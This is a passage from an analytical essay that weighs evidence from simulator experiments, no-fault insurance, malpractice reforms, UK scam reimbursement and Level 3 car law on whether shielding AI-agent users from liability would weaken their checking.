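
### A reminder before a simulated drive

*Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* (Souders, Agrawal and Peeta, 2022) tested a reminder on 134 people in a driving simulator. Everyone watched a video about the driver's role at each level of automation and about the simulated car, a Level 3 system. The video ended by reminding half of them to keep paying attention to road hazards and be ready to take over, while the other half saw an ending about the benefits that more advanced automation might one day bring. Neither the participants nor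 the experimenter who dealt with them knew which group they were in.

They then took three drives of seven to ten minutes each while doing sums on a tablet. An eye tracker measured what share of the time they looked at the road. The researchers estimated that drivers who had heard about future benefits watched the road about 14% less than those who had received the reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 36% less watching to 15% more. The experiment did not detect an effect, but the data are still compatible with the reminder having raised road-watching by half.

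The decline over time was clearer. Among drivers who had received the reminder, the share of time spent watching the road fell by an estimated 22% from one drive to the next, with an interval from 5% to 37%. Even if the reminder helped at first, it did not stop drivers from looking away more as they got used to the car. This may partly be because they got better at glancing between the road and the tablet, since they also left themselves more time to avoid a collision on later drives. But the drives always came in the same order, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from differences between the events.

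This was a weak test of accountability because both groups had learned what a driver has to do, and both believed that their pay depended partly on road safety (in fact everyone received $45). The only difference was that one group had just heard an extra sentence or two about the driver's role, which didn't mention who would pay for a crash. DeGuzman (2023) likewise found few differences online between training that stressed drivers' responsibility and training that stressed the limits of driver assistance, though that comparison does not show what happens without either.

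### A bonus for accuracy

Perhaps words are too weak and people need money at stake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 online workers. The task closely resembles the phone company's review. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy.

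The bonus had no meaningful effect. The sample was big enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the incentive was weak. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, on top of £1.95 for the task. Most workers could improve a little and still win nothing, whereas a fully liable user saves money with each error caught. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers were already doing their best. They caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules, which more money would not have taught them.

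Requiring workers to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong had more effect than the bonus. They flagged fewer figures and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but a company that cares mainly about missed errors would be worse off. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. The phone company might therefore gain more from a one-click "wrong" button, or from a reviewer who is sceptical of AI, than from a small bonus.

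The workers without the bonus were still paid, and they had used the platform many times before, so the experiment doesn't show how far their effort would fall if they lost their existing reasons to try.

### People who have only one button to press

People can also feel more or less responsible without any change in their formal duties. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or from only four, two or one because an AI had blocked the rest as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about moral responsibility.

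Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest. Those with two, four or six did not differ detectably, so even a choice between two actions seems enough to keep people feeling responsible. The one-action group could also reject the action, although this would not have saved the drone. They did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how carefully they checked. The one-action group made better decisions because the AI had removed the wrong options for them. But if feeling accountable helps people check, as the pilot study suggests, a company could weaken that feeling by accident. If the phone company's reviewer can approve an edit but has no practical way to correct it, she might stop feeling responsible for the edits, even though the company remains liable for all of them.

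### For what, to whom and how soon

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier experiments a researcher was present as an authority figure. People tend to comply with authority, so the researcher's presence might explain some of the apparent effect of accountability. Wilkins asked 40 people to play a resource-management game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The second condition is closer to a liability shield than most control conditions are, because it removes the prospect of being questioned.

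The people who expected an interview shared more resources with their partner, and the players' and the partner's scores differed significantly between the groups. Yet they did not rate themselves significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. This suggests that accountability can change behaviour without changing what people report about it, or that the question was a poor measure. The experiment used eleven measures on 40 people, so the result needs repeating. It shows that an absent audience can affect behaviour, but not that it improves vigilance, because sharing resources is different from catching errors.

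| Experiment | What people answered for | To whom | When | Effect on checking or errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Overall performance or accuracy | Experimenter | During the study | Fewer automation errors |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Reasons for their choices | Experimenter | Right after the task | No increase in checking |
| Wilkins | Decisions in the game | Interviewer | Right after the game | Not measured |
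| Souders and colleagues | Road safety, in both groups | Experimenter, through pay | End of the session | None detected from the extra reminder |
| Beck and colleagues | Accuracy, if in the top 10% | Researchers, through a bonus | Soon after the task | None of any size |

Holding people accountable for outcomes worked in the one experiment that compared different kinds of accountability, while holding them accountable for their reasoning failed in Kupfer's experiment. The tasks, participants and wording all differed, so these results don't show that accountability for outcomes works better. Liability law uses both kinds, since vicarious liability depends on the outcome and negligence depends on the company's own conduct.

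Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability between people usually helps most when they learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience. Liability meets both conditions fairly well. A company knows before it deploys an agent that someone may sue, and it cannot know which judge or jury will decide whether its supervision was adequate.

Liability compares much less favorably on delay. Every consequence in the table came during the study or soon after it, and no experiment compared a prompt consequence with a distant one.

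### Why a lawsuit is different from an interview

Suppose the phone company's reviewer handles 200 edits a day, and one in 50 of the errors she misses leads to a lawsuit two years later. By then she has reviewed about 100,000 more edits and no longer remembers the one that caused the lawsuit. A student in an experiment who expects an interview within the hour is nearly certain to face it and can still remember what she did. Because a lawsuit is much later and less likely than the interview, the experiment could overstate how much liability increases the reviewer's attention.

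The experiments could also understate the effect of liability. The students risked only an awkward conversation, whereas a lawsuit could put a self-employed bookkeeper out of business. A message about data protection law that had no effect on students choosing imaginary employees might influence someone who has just read about a colleague's bankruptcy. The experiments cannot show how people weigh a larger penalty against a longer wait and a smaller chance of having to pay it.

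The sessions were also short, whereas complacency can take weeks to develop. The simulated flights in Skitka's first experiment lasted little more than an hour in total, and Souders's drives lasted less than half an hour. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of making people accountable lasts. An announcement that improves checking for an hour might have no effect by the end of the month, or checking might become a habit if managers repeat the announcement.

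Most importantly, a company that might have to pay in a lawsuit two years from now can make its reviewer answerable much sooner. Its managers can ask the reviewer every Friday to explain a few of that week's decisions. The laboratory experiments resemble those meetings much more than they resemble the lawsuit. If an indemnity leads the managers to cancel the meetings, the reviewer loses the kind of accountability that helped the students. The experiments didn't include managers, so they cannot show whether an indemnity would lead managers to do this.

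## Compare cases in which liability was reduced or removed

Making people expect a lawsuit is much harder for an experimenter than making them expect an interview, but legislatures and regulators can change whether millions of people expect to be sued. Nobody has yet studied users of AI agents before and after a legislature shielded them from liability, so the nearest evidence comes from American drivers and doctors and from British bank customers.

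### Drivers under no-fault laws

An American driver who carelessly injured someone traditionally had to pay for the harm. Under a *no-fault* law, each person's own insurer pays for their injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and people can sue the other driver only if their injuries exceed a threshold of cost or severity. By 1975, 16 states had adopted such a law. Most of them made insurance compulsory at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change affected how people drove.

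Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, using data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year, and found that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%. The standard error in their 2003 working paper implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Deaths also rose more where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had been keeping drivers careful.

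The size of the effect is less certain than that interval suggests. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the study, puts it at about 10%. The working paper's coefficient implies a larger effect, about 120 extra deaths a year in a state of average population, where the usual number was around 1,000. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each law's passage, the estimate shrank by about 70% and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample. Drivers might also have taken years to become less careful, or something else might have been slowly raising deaths in those states.

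It is also not obvious why no-fault laws would cause deaths. A fatal crash would normally meet the threshold for a lawsuit, so the victim's family could still sue. The laws mostly removed liability for lesser injuries, so they could raise deaths only if people drove less carefully in general or drove more.

Other studies have produced conflicting results. According to Cohen and Dehejia, Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Zador and Lund found the opposite four years later when they repeated her analysis with more data. Two other studies found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found higher fatal accident rates under no-fault between 1982 and 1994, even after allowing for the possible influence of accident rates on which states adopted it. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing for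 Jotwell in 2015, notes that some studies found marked increases in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which had pure no-fault systems. She considers the evidence mixed after nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect.

Compulsory car insurance is more like Cowbell's policy, because victims can still sue but an insurer pays. Cohen and Dehejia found that it cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%, with no significant direct effect on traffic deaths. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, became more careful and offset the carelessness of the newly insured.

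They then used the laws to estimate the effect of insurance itself, and found that deaths rise by 2% when one more driver in a hundred is insured. That is hard to believe, because if those drivers had been causing an average share of deaths, about 1%, they would have to cause three times as many once insured. Many of them probably also had few assets to lose in court, so insurance should have changed their incentives relatively little. *On the road again* also found more road deaths between 1982 and 2006 where states raised the minimum amount of cover, but that is an association and does not make the 2% estimate more plausible.

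### Doctors whose patients cannot sue, or can win less

Careless doctors, unlike careless drivers, hurt other people but not themselves. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies the American military, where some doctors had nearly full immunity. Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their dependents could, and everyone could sue over care in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups, using the closure of some military hospitals, which changed where patients were treated.

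Frakes and Gruber found that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attribute much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests. They call their evidence "suggestive", and some harm may have been too rare or too mild to show up in their data.

Caps on damages, a different reform, seem to have hurt patients. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina capped *non-economic damages*, which compensate patients for harms such as pain and suffering but not for lost earnings or medical bills. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that certain non-fatal injuries in hospitals became more common after states introduced caps. An earlier version of the study, which Engstrom reviewed, compared the five states with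 26 others that adopted no cap in those years and found 10% to 15% more preventable injuries of many kinds. The increase was gradual, and the additional mistakes were usually not fatal.

Engstrom finds this surprising, because malpractice law puts little pressure on individual doctors. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Most doctors have insurance, and their own record usually doesn't affect their premiums, so a cap mainly saves insurers money. Zabinski and Black also identified injuries from billing records, which miss some of them, and they acknowledge that another change in those five states could explain the result.

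Unlike Zabinski and Black, most other researchers have not found that caps hurt patients. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used hospital discharge records and found no evidence of worse care after caps. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed over 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and concluded that caps generally do not worsen outcomes. A hospital association funded the review, and Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a study may find no effect simply because its estimate is too imprecise.

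Frakes and Jena found that care may improve when the law starts to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. The legal standard may therefore affect patients more than the amount a successful plaintiff can collect.

### How both medical findings can be right

Immunity did no measurable harm, while a cap did, even though a cap only reduces liability. This may be because some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits doesn't help patients. A doctor who orders a scan only to protect herself can skip it without hurting anyone, but patients will suffer if she takes less care to prevent infections. Less liability could reduce both kinds of precaution, which would explain why Frakes and Gruber saw fewer tests while Zabinski and Black saw more injuries.

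The two comparisons also reflect decisions by different people. In a military hospital, the same staff and procedures serve soldiers who cannot sue and relatives who can. Comparing these patients shows what doctors do differently for each group, but not what the hospital does for everyone. The hospital also has a reason to keep its procedures safe as long as some of its patients can sue. A statewide cap reduces the damages a hospital could owe to any of its patients. Its managers might then spend less on safety, and the results would appear gradually, as they did in the five states. This explanation fits the results of both studies, but neither tested it.

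If it is right, the phone company should worry less about how its reviewer reacts to a shield than about how its managers do. The managers might not replace a reviewer who leaves, or might let the queue grow a little each quarter. A study comparing the company's edits in the month before the shield with those in the first month after it would miss most of these changes.

The medical evidence that less checking did no harm probably applies less well to the phone company. A hospital can charge a patient's insurer for an unnecessary scan, while the phone company pays for all its own checks and so has little reason to make useless ones. If a liability shield leads it to check less, the checks it drops will more often be ones worth making. A consultant who bills clients for time spent checking her agent's work is more like the hospital.

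### Bank customers who get their money back

In an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The victim approves the payment, much as a user might approve a purchase that an AI agent has got wrong. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

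Customers still have some reason to be careful. The sending firm may deduct an *excess* of up to £100 from each claim. It may also refuse to pay a customer who falls short of the *consumer standard of caution*, which requires customers to take account of relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the firm's questions and, where required, agree to a police report. Neither the excess nor the standard applies to people whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

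Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, estimates that scam losses were about 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which the evaluation treats as a sign that the rule worked. That is plausible, since those firms had the most to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Some criminals may have switched to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from international scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

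The evaluation found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Its main indicator is the share of claims that firms rejected for lack of caution, which was only about 3% by value. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) also reports a rejection rate of 3% for the 18 months to March 2026. But this rate depends on the firms as much as on the customers. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases for lack of caution, while others rejected none, and firms told the evaluators that the standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

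The more serious problem is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in a January 2025 survey, and people cannot become less careful because of a protection they have never heard of. Many customers also had some protection already. Frontier Economics describes a voluntary code, introduced in 2019, that covered about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. Firms reimbursed 54% of losses before the rule and 65% afterwards, so customers' share fell only from 46% to 35%. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of "reckless consumer behaviour". That is accurate, but it offers little reassurance that users would stay vigilant under a shield they know well.

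The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of low-value scams. Reimbursement is unlikely to have caused this rise by making people careless, because a £100 excess takes a larger share of small claims than of large ones. Frontier Economics found some evidence that criminals were splitting their demands into several smaller payments.

The British rule shows that total harm can fall even when the person who approves a payment is shielded. Because banks and other payment firms faced having to pay for losses, they monitored transactions more closely, held suspicious payments and improved their warnings. A damages cap, by contrast, leaves part of the loss with an injured patient, who could have done little to prevent it. An AI vendor that indemnifies its users is in a similar position to the payment firms, because it can improve the product. If users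 were immune and nobody else had to pay, the users' customers would bear the loss.

### What carries over to an AI agent

| Shielded person | Controls the risk moment by moment? | Also gets hurt? | Are errors visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | Often, in the same crash | Yes |
| Doctor | Largely | Not physically | Often not to the patient |
| Bank customer | Only until the payment leaves | Yes, at least until the refund | Usually, but sometimes after many months |
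| Phone company with an AI agent | Only through its settings and checks | Sometimes, if customers leave | Often only if somebody looks |

A driver who stops paying attention can cause a crash within seconds. If the phone company's reviewer stops reading the agent's edits and one in 100 is wrong, the other 99 do no harm. The same loss of attention should therefore do less damage with a reliable agent than in an ordinary car. The reviewer may also be complacent already, which would leave her less attention to lose than a driver from the 1970s, who had to steer. But drivers still risk their own lives when nobody can sue them, so liability may matter more to a user whose agent harms only other people.

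Hidden errors make the comparison harder, because they weaken liability as well as reputation. A customer who never discovers an overcharge won't sue over it. If as few victims sue over agents' errors as over medical negligence, a shield removes a threat that was already weak. The phone company's position is most like a hospital's, since other people bear most of the harm and many of them never learn what went wrong, but researchers disagree most about the effect of liability in hospitals.

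### The size of effect to expect

Where researchers have found that reducing liability increases harm, the increase is usually about 5% to 15%. Many studies have found no effect, and at least one has found the reverse. Rubin and Shepherd estimate that American tort reforms, including caps on damages, were associated with 24,000 fewer non-traffic accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They suggest that lower liability costs could make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people might take more precautions themselves. Customers who know they cannot claim for an agent's mistakes might likewise read their bills more closely. Because such results conflict, *Does Tort Deter?*, by van Rooij and Brownlee, calls the evidence inconclusive. On balance, the cases weakly suggest a modest loss of care.

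If the phone company's reviewer catches 75 of every 100 wrong edits, 25 reach customers. If her catch rate fell to between 71% and 74%, 26 to 29 would get through, and harm would rise by 5% to 15%. Her managers would probably not notice such a small drop, but the extra harm could be considerable across millions of edits.

The increase in harm from shielding users of AI agents could exceed these percentages, because no-fault laws and damages caps removed only part of people's liability, and most of the drivers and doctors they affected already had insurance. Immunity would remove far more of the exposure of a self-employed bookkeeper who has savings but no insurance. She might stop checking altogether if the remaining threat were too small to justify the effort. For a partial shield given to a user who already has insurance, a reasonable guess is between no extra harm and about 15% more. None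 of these cases provides a figure for complete immunity given to a user who has little else to lose.

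## Examine Level 3 cars, where the law does shield the user

The drivers and doctors in those reforms did the work themselves, and the bank customers at least approved each payment. The user of a Level 3 car hands over all the driving for part of the journey and may look away until the car prompts her to take over. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains an immunity from prosecution for such users, so her legal position resembles one that lawmakers might create for users of AI agents.

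### What the British immunity covers

Part 2 of the Act, headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, calls the protected person the *user-in-charge*. Under section 46, she must be in a car that the government has authorised for such a user, have the self-driving feature on, and be in a position to control the car but not be controlling it. Someone who climbs into the back seat no longer fits the definition and may also be committing the new offence of using a car with nobody in a position to control it, which carries up to two years in prison.

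Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or failing to indicate. The immunity extends to civil penalty charges, such as those for driving in a bus lane. It also covers some of what happens just after the user takes the wheel. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a lorry and she takes the wheel too late to prevent a crash. She commits no offence if, from that moment, she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

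The user still needs a licence and must be sober, because the immunity does not cover her condition or qualifications. Under section 49, she counts as the driver for other purposes. Her duties include insuring the car, checking that any load is secure and making sure that children wear seatbelts, according to the 2022 joint report in which the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed the scheme. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, adds that she must stay awake and in the driving seat. She does not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car signals her to take over, but she may not use a mobile phone.

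Section 48 withdraws the immunity in several situations. Users are still liable for leaving the car parked illegally, for not paying a toll, and for tampering with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

The Act also creates an offence of turning on the self-driving feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with a badly damaged tyre. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies. The Act therefore requires users to take care before the car starts driving itself, but requires little care while it does. American Express's planned cover for agents' purchases follows the same pattern.

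### When the immunity ends

British law calls a takeover request a *transition demand*, and the time the user has to respond the *transition period*. Her legal position changes as follows:

| Moment | Who is driving? | Can prosecutors charge the user over the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The car | No |
| During the transition period | The car, until the user takes over | No, while the car is driving |
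| After the user takes control | The user | Yes, but not for a crash the car had already made unavoidable |
| After the period ends without a response | The car, which must deal safely with the situation | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to do that |

Some summaries get the timing wrong. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, a law firm's account of the call for evidence, describes the demand as "automatically disengaging the self-driving feature". Under section 7, the car must go on driving itself, safely and legally, throughout the transition period. The Law Commissions had recommended the same timing. Their proposal, reproduced in a UK government policy paper, was that a user who ignores the demand should acquire a driver's responsibilities at the end of the period. Under the Act, a user who is holding a magazine when the alarm sounds therefore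 has the whole period to put it down and work out what is happening on the road, whereas on the law firm's account the car would stop driving itself at the first beep.

The Act does not fix the length of that period. An international regulation on automated lane keeping systems, which let a car drive itself along a motorway, sets a minimum of ten seconds. According to the call for evidence, a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving in general has no minimum and leaves carmakers to justify the period they choose. In a criminal case, the user must prove that she was in charge of a self-driving car and that the period had not ended, and she will probably need the car's records to do so.

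The immunity also covers dangers that the car does not detect. Suppose the user glances up from a film and sees that her car is heading for a fallen ladder, but no alarm has sounded. If she does nothing, section 47 protects her from a driving offence. If she takes the wheel, she becomes the driver, and a court can judge what she does next. Doing nothing therefore carries less risk of prosecution, but she will almost certainly brake anyway because a crash could injure her.

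### Why nobody has yet relied on it

The British immunity was not in force on 12 June 2026, the date of the latest official text of the Act. Only two minor sections of Part 2 were in force, on tampering with a vehicle's software and fitting unsuitable parts. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft was open until 9 September. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, appeared the next day. Without an authorised car there is no user-in-charge, so the immunity could not yet have made anyone less careful.

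People can also act as if they were shielded from liability when they are not. A driver who believes that her Level 2 car is self-driving may stop watching the road while she is still fully liable. From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in British marketing only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. The concern, as Simmons & Simmons explain, is that looser marketing creates dangerous misconceptions about what drivers have to do. AI agents have no equivalent rule, and a user who reads that her agent is "autonomous" might misjudge who pays for its mistakes.

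### Where Germany, Mercedes and China draw the line

Germany treats the undetected danger differently. Under section 1b of its Road Traffic Act, a driver may turn away from the traffic while the car drives itself, but must remain alert enough to take over without delay. She has to take over when the car prompts her to, and also when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. If heavy snow falls and the system is not meant for snow, a German driver cannot wait for the alarm. The fallen ladder is a harder case, because an obstacle on the road does not necessarily put the system outside its intended conditions.

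The German duty preserves some vigilance, but it is hard to obey. A person who may legally watch a film must still notice whatever a court might later call obvious, and many things look obvious after a crash. The British rule is easier to follow because it depends on one signal, but it relies more heavily on the car issuing that signal.

Carmakers can also shield drivers from liability. *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, a British press report from 2022, describes the company's promise for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic. The promise is narrower than the headline suggests, because it covers accidents caused by faults in the technology but not those caused by a driver's failure to meet their duty of care. When the car meets roadworks or bad weather, it gives a ten-second warning, and Mercedes will not pay for a crash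 if the driver fails to take over in time.

A promise like this can spare the user the cost of an accident, as a vendor's indemnity would, but no company can promise that the police won't prosecute. Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, which studies vehicle safety, called it "too crude" to make the carmaker liable in all circumstances. He thought cases where the driver had refused to take back the wheel would be awkward, and that insurers would need data showing whether the driver or the car was in control.

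China may go further than either. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that Beijing appears inclined to make the carmaker liable for both crashes and traffic violations while a Level 3 system is on. If the final law covers compensation as well as penalties, it would also shield users from civil liability. The August 2026 proposal was still a draft, and how much it protects users will depend on what they must do when the car signals them to take over.

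### What people do when they may look away

Researchers at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University used driving simulators to test how well 97 people respond to takeover requests. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports results for 87. On each person's eight drives, the car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes while the person did an assigned activity or nothing. It then beeped and displayed a request to take over, because of roadworks or because a traffic jam was clearing. The researchers told people to take control "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and did not mention a ten-second limit.

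| Activity before the request | Average time to take over, UCL | Average time, Loughborough | Fully stopped and put away, UCL | Fully stopped, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 seconds | 3.2 to 3.6 seconds | – | – |
| Drinking water | 3.1 | 3.9 | 88% | 88% |
| Pretending to eat popcorn | 4.0 | 4.6 | 81% | 79% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.3 | 4.5 | 90% | 96% |
| Doing a puzzle | 4.4 | 4.7 | 80% | 83% |
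| Watching a film on a phone in a cradle | 4.3 | 4.6 | 16% | 44% |
| Playing a game on a handheld phone | 4.6 | 5.3 | 12% | 83% |

The activities added at most about two seconds to the average, and most people took over well within ten seconds. But one person who reacts too late can cause a crash, and the slowest took 24.4 seconds to put down a magazine and start driving. With a ten-second transition period, that person would have lost the British immunity more than 14 seconds before starting to drive. It is unclear how many people took longer than ten seconds, because the study gives the number as "some" in one place and "many" in another.

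At UCL, only 12% of people stopped the game and put the phone away. Many of the others put it on the passenger seat with the music still playing, and kept glancing at it or trying to switch it off as they drove. Others left the film running. Britain bans phones for users-in-charge and requires built-in screens to switch off automatically, so a user who obeyed the law would not have this problem.

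At Loughborough, 83% put the game away. This may be because people there had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, while at UCL they took over as soon as they touched the wheel or a pedal. Having to say you are ready may remind you to finish what you are doing. If so, it would be a simple safeguard that designers of AI agents could copy. However, the Loughborough group had only 24 people, and the two simulators differed in other ways.

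People rarely checked their mirrors. From the takeover request until the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked in the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second, and five people never looked in any mirror on any drive. People who had been doing nothing hardly used their mirrors either, so the cause may be the simulator, or uncertainty about what a good takeover involves, rather than the films and magazines.

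The effect on driving afterwards was similarly mixed. At UCL, people took about 19 seconds to slow down for the roadworks whether they had been playing the phone game or doing nothing. When the traffic jam cleared, though, phone users were significantly slower to speed up. No activity had a significant effect on how well people stayed in their lane.

The study probably makes takeovers look easier in some respects than they will be. Nobody had been sitting in the car for an hour, and the requests came with plenty of warning. The Department for Transport also cites an experiment by Marti and colleagues in which people who were completely absorbed in another task had more collisions after an unplanned takeover. In another experiment, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control. A driver who takes the wheel within ten seconds may therefore not yet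 be driving well. But people who know about a deadline might react faster than the volunteers did, especially if they could be prosecuted for missing it.

In a separate simulator study, 30 drivers paid less attention to the road as they got used to a Level 3 system over six sessions. Souders and colleagues found the same in their reminder experiment.

A Level 2 driver who looks at the road less would be failing to do her job. In a Level 3 car, the designers may have intended this, since a system that people have to keep watching would offer them little benefit. A falling share of glances at the road therefore cannot show that a Level 3 user has become complacent. To show that, researchers would have to find out whether she is no longer ready for a takeover request, for example because she has fallen asleep, or no longer notices a danger that the car has missed.

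### Immunity never arrives alone

None of these experiments can show how immunity affects vigilance. Everyone in the government's study received the same instructions, and nobody would have faced prosecution for a simulated crash. The researchers also told people to read or play games, so the results do not show how often people would choose to look away.

A comparison between real Level 2 and Level 3 cars would not solve this, because a person who moves from one to the other experiences several changes at once:

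| | Level 2 car | Level 3 car under the British Act |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for how the car drives | Driver fully liable | User immune until she takes over or her time runs out |
| Looking away | Forbidden | Allowed |
| When the car needs help | Driver must notice for herself | Car must give a warning she can perceive |
| Standard the car must meet | Safe with a driver watching | Safe with nobody watching |

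If researchers found that Level 3 users look at the road half as much as Level 2 drivers, legal immunity might explain all of the difference or none of it. Permission to look away could easily have that effect on its own, because even Level 2 drivers, who have neither permission nor immunity, pay less attention when they trust the car.

An experiment could separate the causes by giving everyone the same car and alarm. Each participant would start with £100. Half would lose £50 if the car crashed while driving itself, and the other half would lose nothing. The experimenter would also allow half of each group to look away and tell the rest to watch the road. Everyone would lose money for failing to respond to an alarm, because users-in-charge remain liable for that. After several sessions, the car would head for an obstacle without sounding the alarm, and the experimenter would record who intervened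 in time.

If people who were allowed to look away caught the same share of these silent failures whether or not they had money at stake, the immunity would probably reduce vigilance very little. If those with money at stake caught more, the immunity would be removing a safeguard. The experimenter should also count needless interventions, because a person who fears losing £50 might grab the wheel when the car is driving correctly.

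Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% and 60% of silent failures, if each person faced one failure. The government's study analysed data from 87 people in total. Giving each person many failures would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also teach them not to trust the car. Losing £50 is also much less frightening than a criminal trial, so finding no effect would not rule out an effect from real legal liability.

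Researchers may be able to test this more cheaply by studying changes in the law. The Department for Transport has asked whether it should lift any of the bans on what a user-in-charge may do. If it allowed phones a few years after the immunity took effect, researchers could measure how the extra permission affects vigilance while liability stays the same. China could provide the opposite comparison if people there are already using Level 3 cars when liability moves to the carmaker. Their legal exposure would change that day while their cars and alarms stayed the same. Researchers would still need to check that users knew about the new law.

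### Does the immunity give up anything worth keeping?

Supporters of the British approach can argue that the law no longer requires something people cannot do. Pilots and Level 2 drivers watch automation imperfectly even when they are fully liable. Asking people to supervise may also make them less fit to take over. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which 27% of people supervising an automated car showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read. A legal duty to keep watching would often just identify somebody to punish after a crash, as happened with Uber's safety driver in Arizona.

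The Act also makes someone other than the user responsible for preventing accidents. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally when nobody is monitoring it. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, must ensure that the car continues to meet this test and must have enough money to do so. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. As with the British payment rule, the law shields the user and places a duty on another party. An immunity for users of AI agents would lack that second element if it put no duty on the developer.

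Critics can reply that the replacement is still unproven. Parliament enacted the immunity before anyone had settled how long the transition period should be or what standard the cars must meet in practice. In the government's own study, awake volunteers who had been in the car for a few minutes sometimes took longer than ten seconds to respond. More seriously, an alarm is useful only if the car detects that it needs help. If the car misses a danger, the last protection is a user who happens to look up, and the Act gives her no legal reason to do so.

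The slow takeovers are good evidence about permission to look away and about how long the alarm should last. They are weaker evidence against the immunity than they seem, because the British user is liable again once the time allowed for taking over runs out. The immunity covers her for the period before that, including any silent failures, which the government's study did not test. Anyone objecting to the immunity itself has to show that the threat of prosecution would make users catch more silent failures.

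Users who are allowed to look away may catch few silent failures even when they are liable. If they already missed 95 of every 100, immunity could make them miss at most five more.

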